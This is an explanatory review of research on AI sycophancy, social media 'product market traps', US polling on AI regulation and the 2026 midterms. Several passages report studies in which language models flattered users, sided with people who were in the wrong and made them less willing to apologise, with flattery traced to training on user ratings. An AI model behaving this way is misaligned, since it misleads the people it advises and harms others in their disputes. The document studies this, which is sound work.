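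Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy was. They gave 11 language models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

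The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about an invented conflict and imagined being the person who had asked an AI for advice. Some saw a reply that took that person's side, and others saw one that agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. The table compares the sycophantic version with the other.

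| What participants rated | Invented conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or otherwise repair things | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the AI's replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. The version Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 people.

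In the first experiment, however, the alternative to flattery was a reply saying the person was wrong. People may have disliked the criticism more than they liked the flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* by adding a neutral assistant, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. They had 500 Americans briefly discuss a personal problem with this assistant, a sycophantic one and one that challenged their views. The assistants appeared in random order as Models A, B and C. Participants then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to.

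People chose the sycophantic assistant 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choice. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, and those who picked the challenging assistant more often said that it was the most objective. Many people therefore seem to have chosen the sycophantic assistant because they liked talking to it, rather than for its advice.

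This differs from what people say they want. In a separate study by the same researchers, 228 people rated how important various kinds of support would be if they took a personal problem to an AI or to someone close to them. They cared much less about understanding and validation from an AI than from a person, but cared equally about practical advice from either. Someone could sincerely say she wants information from an assistant and then prefer the one that makes her feel understood.

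### Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant

To test whether a pleasant first impression wears off, Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations about personal matters with the same type of AI assistant, and a fourth group used no assistant. The researchers chose topics in which the user was doing or considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, because an assistant that agreed could do harm.

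People with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one, and their feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people.

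About 16% of people in the AI groups did not complete all their sessions, with no significant difference between the types of assistant. Because the researchers paid a bonus for finishing, this is only weak evidence that people will tolerate a less flattering assistant. All the assistants ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the researchers made the neutral one by having a model remove approving language from its replies. This may have left the replies a little flat, so part of the preference for the sycophantic assistant could be a preference for livelier writing.

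Whether preferring agreement counts as preferring misalignment depends on whose wishes matter and when. If alignment means giving people what they choose in the moment, the sycophantic assistant was the best aligned of the three for most users. But a person who asks for advice about a quarrel presumably wants to handle it well, and the replies in the earlier experiments made people more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. The advice also affects the other person in the quarrel, who isn't asked to rate it.

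Companies that train assistants on users' choices will find it hard to satisfy everyone. Of the 500 people who compared three assistants, 273 chose the sycophantic one. A company that gave everyone this most popular version would also be giving it to the 227 people who chose another. Offering a choice would help them, but it wouldn't protect the other 273 from bad advice. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users choose a style is unlikely to be enough, and that developers will have to reduce sycophancy in the models themselves.

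Participants in these experiments chose between Models A, B and C without a description such as "an assistant trained to win your approval", so the results don't show whether knowing about the training would change their choices. Some Reddit users blamed ChatGPT's flattery on its training, and a belief like that might make the same reply less attractive. It might also make no difference, since people can enjoy a compliment even when they know it comes from a salesman. Researchers could test this by repeating the three-way choice and telling half the participants how each assistant was trained.

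### Using something you wish didn't exist

Companies often treat continued use as a sign of approval, as Twitter did in 2016. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which many regular users of a platform would have paid to get rid of it.

Researchers first asked more than 1,000 American college students for the lowest payment they would accept to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, they told each student that they would later pick an amount at random. If it was at least as high as her price, she could receive an offer to deactivate her account for that amount. She had no reason to exaggerate, because naming too high a price could only lose her a deal she would have liked.

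The researchers then changed what would happen to everyone else.

| Average answer among users of the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted for leaving when other participants at their university were also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants at their university to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |

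TikTok looks valuable to its users in the first row and harmful to them in the last. Both can be true because leaving alone is different from leaving together. By these averages, using TikTok while others use it is worth $55 more to users than leaving alone, and a campus without TikTok is worth $24 more than using it. A campus without TikTok is therefore worth $79 more than leaving alone. For Instagram, the difference is $53.

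Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Each new user makes life a little worse for people who stay away, until they join too. When asked why they kept using a platform they wished didn't exist, people most often gave fear of missing out as their main reason (76% for Instagram and 40% for TikTok). By comparison, only 5% of participants would have preferred a world without a maps app, which people don't use to keep up with their friends.

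Users disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having it on campus, compared with 46% of Instagram users, so most Instagram users did not want to pay to remove it. The answers also depended on the question. When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the platform. Perhaps some wanted a month's rest from TikTok but didn't want to lose it for good. Students who live among their friends may also feel more pressure to join in than older people do.

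The experiment also measured students' opinions of a whole platform, not of its ranking algorithm. A student might want to be rid of Instagram because the algorithm keeps showing her upsetting things, or because she is tired of her friends' holiday photos. Changing the algorithm's objective would help with the first problem but might not help with the second. The results therefore show that people can heavily use a platform they strongly disapprove of, but not that they want a feed with a different objective.

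Assistants probably create less of a trap. A person who switches from ChatGPT to Claude doesn't lose touch with anyone, so staying with ChatGPT should be better evidence that she likes it. But it is evidence only about the qualities she can notice. She may be satisfied because she hasn't seen what is wrong with the assistant, just as some people delegate decisions to an AI because they wrongly expect it to choose as they would.

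### What would a better assistant be worth?

The same method could measure how much people would pay for alignment. Researchers could offer people two equally capable assistants, only one of which tells them when they are wrong, and ask how much more they would pay each month for that one. People who want a more candid assistant should be willing to pay something extra for it.

The answer might well be negative. More than half the people in the three-way comparison preferred the sycophantic assistant when all three were free, and some of them might want a discount to give it up. The description would also matter, because most people would probably say they value honesty and so might pay more for an assistant advertised as "honest" than for the same assistant under a neutral name.

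Researchers would have to ask people twice what they would pay for a candid assistant, once after they had read how each assistant was trained and again after they had used both for a few weeks, to tell whether people value the idea or the product. If the amount started high and then collapsed, it would mean that people liked the idea of a candid assistant much more than they liked using one.

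## Do these beliefs lead to political pressure?

Students who would pay to have TikTok removed from their whole campus can't get that by deleting their own accounts, but a law could remove it for everyone at once. People also give up almost nothing by supporting a law, so someone who enjoys a flattering assistant every evening can still tell a pollster that the government should be stricter with AI companies. Most Americans say the government should do more, but it is harder to establish whether they say so because of what they think AI systems maximize.

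### Who wants more regulation

In February and March 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 American citizens whether the government had done enough to regulate AI. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% said it had done too little, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. When the researchers asked mostly the same people again in June and July, 68% said too little. The increase is small enough to be due to chance.

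The table gives the summer results from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It includes opposition to data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI.

| Group | Government has done too little | Oppose new data centers in their area |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 68% | 61% |
| Democrats | 80% | 69% |
| Independents | 61% | 53% |
| Republicans | 58% | 54% |
| Did not use AI in the past month | 71% | 64% |
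| Used it up to a few times | 70% | 60% |
| Used it many times or almost daily | 63% | 60% |

Majorities of every group want more regulation, including the heaviest users. (The figures for independents come from only 157 people, so they could easily be off by ten points.)

Pessimism explains some of this. In the spring, 83% of people who expected AI to be very bad for the country said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very good. But pessimism and support for regulation don't always go together. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which young adults were the most likely to think AI would be bad for society and for themselves. In the summer Annenberg survey, people over 65 were the least pessimistic age group, with 30% expecting a negative effect, but 70% of them wanted more regulation, a larger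 share than among the more pessimistic 30-to-49 age group.

Opinions about data centers also changed separately from opinions about AI. Opposition to data centers rose by 12 percentage points between the two surveys, while the share of people who expected AI to be bad for the country fell from 42% to 39%. Something other than growing pessimism about AI probably caused the increase, perhaps electricity bills or local campaigns.

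Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports the largest of the three surveys, which questioned 5,154 adults in July 2026. In it, 59% said AI should be strictly regulated because of its potential risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. The researchers weighted the sample to match the population, but respondents came from an online panel that people choose to join, so the sample is less reliable than its size suggests.

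About three-quarters of respondents also supported rules requiring employers, companies and schools to disclose when they use AI to evaluate people. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision about a job, a loan, a college place, parole or priority for a medical procedure. A person can want a human to make these decisions without having any view about what developers trained the AI to do.

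### What the knowledge test can show

The Rutgers researchers also asked people whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate. The average score was 48%, about what guessing would produce if everyone had to choose one answer or the other.

Daily users scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all respondents. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concludes that using AI seems to raise people's confidence much faster than their knowledge. That is plausible, but people who were already confident may also have been more likely to become daily users.

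These averages don't show whether people want strict rules because they don't understand AI or because they do. If 50 of 100 people do well on the test, 50 do badly, and 59 want strict regulation, those 59 could include everyone who did badly or everyone who did well.

| If support for strict regulation is … | Supporters among the 50 who do well | Supporters among the 50 who do badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
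| more common among the knowledgeable | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| about equal | 30 | 29 | 59 |
| more common among the ignorant | 19 | 40 | 59 |

All three rows would produce the same headline figures. To tell them apart, we would need separate scores for supporters and opponents of regulation.

Even that wouldn't show what causes what. Education might affect both a person's score and their politics, and someone who already distrusts AI might read more about its failures. General knowledge of AI, which the Searchlight poll also measured, is different from a belief about what an algorithm optimizes for.

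Another Rutgers question, about whether people had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, comes closer to alignment. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had that confidence. By the summer of 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, which is a likelier explanation for the reversal than anything people had learned about how companies train AI.

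Although the parties had switched places on confidence in AI, majorities of both still wanted it strictly regulated (62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans). Since 56% of Republicans were confident in AI, at least 13% of them must have held both views. Distrust of AI's aims can't be the main reason these people wanted rules.

### Being managed by an algorithm

Researchers can test for cause by randomly assigning people to different experiences. In February 2023, a team did this on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They first surveyed American workers, then offered them more work. Some would catalogue short texts for $1, while others would rate comments for $3, a job described as suited to people good at seeing the bigger picture.

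The researchers told each worker which job she had been given and whether an algorithm or a member of the hiring team had made the decision. They had in fact assigned both the job and the supposed decision-maker at random, and everyone did the same work. Four to seven days later, 1,502 workers completed a final survey, apparently from an unrelated employer, that asked whether governments should use algorithms instead of people for decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and sending out police patrols.

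Having an algorithm for a boss made no detectable difference to workers' views on these policies, even among those who believed an algorithm had turned them down for the better-paid job.

The workers had noticed the algorithm. Those it had supposedly assigned were less satisfied and put less effort into the job, and some complained that an algorithm couldn't know how they would perform. But they didn't seem to connect this annoyance with their views on how governments should use algorithms. Political scientists have found that people often keep personal experiences separate from their politics unless the news or politicians link the two.

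The reading did change the workers' views. Their job was to judge the tone of eight expert comments, and the researchers varied the subject. Compared with workers who read about fashion, those who read mostly about AI's benefits were 12 percentage points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who read mostly about its risks were 8 points less likely. Workers who were initially sceptical of AI also became more favourable towards it after reading about its benefits. Views on using AI in decisions about parole and restraining orders hardly changed.

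If these results apply to feeds and assistants, a bad experience with ChatGPT may not produce a political demand by itself, but an explanation of what went wrong might. There are good reasons to doubt that they apply. The workers encountered an algorithm only once, briefly, when just 15% of them were familiar with ChatGPT, whereas people use feeds for years. The survey also asked about governments using algorithms, not about regulating the companies that make them. And the comments that workers found most persuasive concerned accuracy, workplace safety and racial discrimination, so the experiment didn't test beliefs about what an algorithm optimizes for.

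### Jobs, children and extinction

Campaigners want to know which explanations move people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, a campaign group, and they want the public to demand AI regulation.

In each of 15 questions, every participant saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. A message that people picked equally often as most and least compelling would score zero.

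Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. People were more likely to reject than choose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

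Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The test doesn't show which of these is right, or whether people thought extinction was unlikely.

It also doesn't show how many people would act. Participants had to choose a best message and reject another, even if all four moved them or none did. The researchers wanted to know what would lead people to sign a petition or contact their representative, but they measured which messages people preferred, without requiring anyone to sign a petition.

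Their focus groups suggest that even the winning theme may not produce much political pressure. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain, so they saw a harm but didn't hold anyone else responsible for it.

None of the six themes was about what developers train AI to maximize. The list also left out privacy, which the summer Annenberg survey suggests is an important concern. In that survey, 69% of people expected AI to be bad for privacy, compared with 61% for children's safety online and 58% for jobs.

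Trippenbach and colleagues also draw on a survey that did ask about motives, with about 2,000 respondents in each of five countries, including the United States. In June 2025, 42% of respondents thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. Although suspicion of AI companies was common, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

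### Which failures people notice

In August 2025, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues asked 960 Americans what can go wrong with AI and who should deal with it (*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, 2026).

The researchers invented a chatbot called Waso and wrote 24 scenarios about it, many based on real incidents. In one, a person asks Waso for a recipe without nuts and gets one that contains them. In another, Waso recommends putting down a dog that has diarrhoea. Each participant saw one scenario. About half saw only the beginning, such as the request for a recipe, and had to say what might go wrong.

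Most of them thought of faults they could see in an answer. About 27% mentioned invented information, and 28% mentioned answers that were poor in some other way. They rarely mentioned the developer's earlier decisions, such as what data to collect. People who didn't use AI raised data collection more often than users did, and one non-user objected that AI was built on stolen work.

The scenarios may have encouraged this pattern. A person who imagines herself asking for a recipe is likely to think about a bad recipe, not about how the company trained the chatbot. The participants were also unusually familiar with AI, since 93% used it. But the result fits other evidence that people notice what appears on the screen more readily than the choices behind it.

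Participants wrote their own answers about who should address AI's harms and could name several parties. About 49% named governments and regulators, 47% named AI companies, and only 12% named users. One explained the companies' responsibility by saying, "They built it." These answers don't fit well with the FrameWorks mindset in which people blame whoever misuses AI, but the two studies asked different questions. A person may blame a student for cheating with a chatbot and still think the company should make cheating harder.

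Participants often named the parties with the power to change an AI's objective but rarely mentioned the training that might need changing. Someone who thinks a chatbot merely makes mistakes will ask the company to reduce them, but won't necessarily ask it to stop rewarding answers that users like over answers that are true.

### The 2026 midterms

The American elections of November 2026 tested whether public concern about AI affected votes. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates from both parties campaigned on jobs lost to AI, electricity bills that people blamed on data centers, and the safety of children who use chatbots. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia also opposed data centers in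 their platforms.

Only one of the three campaign themes, children's chatbots, has much to do with what an AI is trained to maximize. A perfectly aligned assistant would still use electricity, and it might take more jobs than a badly aligned one because employers would find it more useful. Parents may worry that a company has trained a chatbot to keep their child talking, but they can also worry about explicit material or bad advice without any belief about what the chatbot maximizes.

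The clearest results came from votes on data centers. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports that opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or expressed opposition to data centers, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

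Some of the opposition seems to have come from broader unease. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, told a Newsweek discussion that people in his focus groups had called data centers "soulless", and that some wondered whether the buildings would be used to spy on them. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI had done.

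It is harder to tell whether any member of Congress lost a seat because of AI. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on their attitude to AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were AI "boosters". This means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was similar, the losers were typical of their party.

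*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI didn't decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) adds that AI was probably connected to issues that did decide votes, such as the economy, corruption and the feeling that the government serves the wealthy. A vote against an AI company may therefore have been a vote against rich people having too much influence, regardless of what the company's models were trained to do.

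### How much voters cared

Polls taken around the election seem to disagree sharply about how much AI mattered. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. CBS News (2026) also reported that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. But when Buchanan's firm, Cygnal, asked what had driven people's votes, AI came last, at 1%.

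These results are compatible because a voter can call six issues major factors, but usually only one can be the main reason for her choice. CBS News says data centers were not the most crucial issue, even though many people considered them important. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes them as "a top issue" for a majority of voters, which is easy to misread as the top issue. The NBC question also combined AI with data centers, so a voter worried only about her electricity bill could have answered yes.

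A policy can have wide support and still put little pressure on politicians. Suppose 68% of a district's voters want more AI regulation, but only 1% would switch candidates over it. If they all left the same candidate for the opponent, the gap between the two would change by two percentage points, because each switch takes a vote from one and gives it to the other. That would decide only a very close race. The other 67% wouldn't change their votes over AI regulation, so a politician could safely ignore them on this issue.

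However, politicians don't know which issues voters will punish them for. Mills reports that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania became more sceptical of data centers as the election approached. Mamo took this as a sign of public pressure, although he hadn't seen the governors' private polling. An issue that decides few votes can also attract a lot of money. Gage puts spending by political groups focused on AI at $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from groups opposed to heavy regulation.

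Some voters may want action against AI companies without having voted on it. Buchanan said that when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, people named AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Their answers suggest a demand for control over powerful businesses more than for models with better objectives.

### What suspicion of feeds adds

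In the same discussion, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily connected the mood to people's longstanding distrust of technology companies, especially social media platforms. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that many people brought up social media companies and their bosses when talking about AI. These remarks show that some people discuss social media and AI together, but not that beliefs about feeds caused anyone to support AI regulation.

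Feeds are an easier political target than AI in one respect, because the harm people notice is closely related to what the system maximizes. People often complain that feeds are hard to stop using, and many platforms do optimize for engagement. The main complaints about AI in the midterms had no such connection. A politician could promise to protect jobs from AI without mentioning how companies train it, but promising to make feeds less addictive would require saying something about how they rank posts.

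Even for feeds, turning a belief into a rule is difficult. A legislature that wants to ban addictive feeds for teenagers could ban those that a company *intended* to be addictive, but then somebody would have to prove the company's motive. In 2018, Facebook could have cited in its defense its stated aim of showing people more posts from friends and family.

The legislature could instead ban the use of personal data to rank posts. In the earlier toy example, a high weight on replies put the political argument above the holiday photo. Under the ban, the platform would have to score both posts using the average teenager's chances of liking and replying rather than this user's. If she is a typical teenager, her chances match the average, so the scores don't change and the argument still comes first. The ban would protect her privacy and might make the feed less absorbing for people with unusual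 tastes, but the platform would still be maximizing engagement.

A third law could forbid ranking by predicted engagement. It is the only one of the three that directly addresses the objective, and a legislator would be unlikely to think of it if she believed the problem was simply that companies are greedy or know too much about their users. But the platform would then have to choose another proxy, which might have its own faults.

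### Useful rules from mistaken beliefs

People don't need an accurate theory to support a good rule. Bill, the thermostat owner, could have supported a campaign to turn thermostats down because of his mistaken theory of the furnace, and the campaign would have saved just as much fuel.

The same could happen with AI. A rule about what a system does can work even if the public is wrong about why the system does it. Suppose a voter supports a law requiring independent testing before release because she thinks a company deliberately made its chatbot flatter people to keep them subscribed, but the flattery was an accident of training on users' ratings. If the testers look for flattery, they will find it whichever explanation is true.

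Public anger has stopped harmful algorithms before. In the Netherlands, a biased algorithm for detecting fraud in child benefits led to false accusations against thousands of families, and the government resigned over the outcry in 2021. Britain's education department scrapped an algorithm it had used to replace exam grades during the pandemic. The families and students could see the harm and knew which government was responsible, so they could object without knowing the formula.

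Trippenbach and colleagues similarly argue that campaigns about jobs and children would make AI a more important political issue, which would create pressure for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. They say that lobbyists and officials mostly decide what happens when the public pays little attention to an issue.

Events since the midterms give this some support. Democrats won large majorities in Congress for many reasons, few of them to do with AI, but Hashim expects the result to make strong AI legislation more likely. He predicts a law in the first few months of 2027 that sets tough safety standards and requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask companies how they test models before release and monitor them afterwards. Such testing could uncover a badly chosen objective, though hardly any candidates campaigned on objectives.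 These are only forecasts, and President Trump would still have to sign any bill or Congress would have to override his veto.

There is a good case against relying on this pressure, because voters angry about electricity bills may be satisfied with a moratorium on data centers. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American data center capacity. A moratorium might slow the development of more capable AI and give researchers more time to make it safe. But it wouldn't change what any company trains its models to do, and politicians could cite it as proof that they had dealt with AI.

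Mistaken beliefs also make it harder for voters to judge the rules they get. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, suspects that some AI companies want regulation that looks serious but requires little of them. For example, a law requiring chatbots to suggest a break after an hour would appeal to people who think chatbots are designed to be addictive, and a company could comply in an afternoon. But the law wouldn't stop a chatbot from flattering its users, such as by telling someone that a bad business plan is brilliant.
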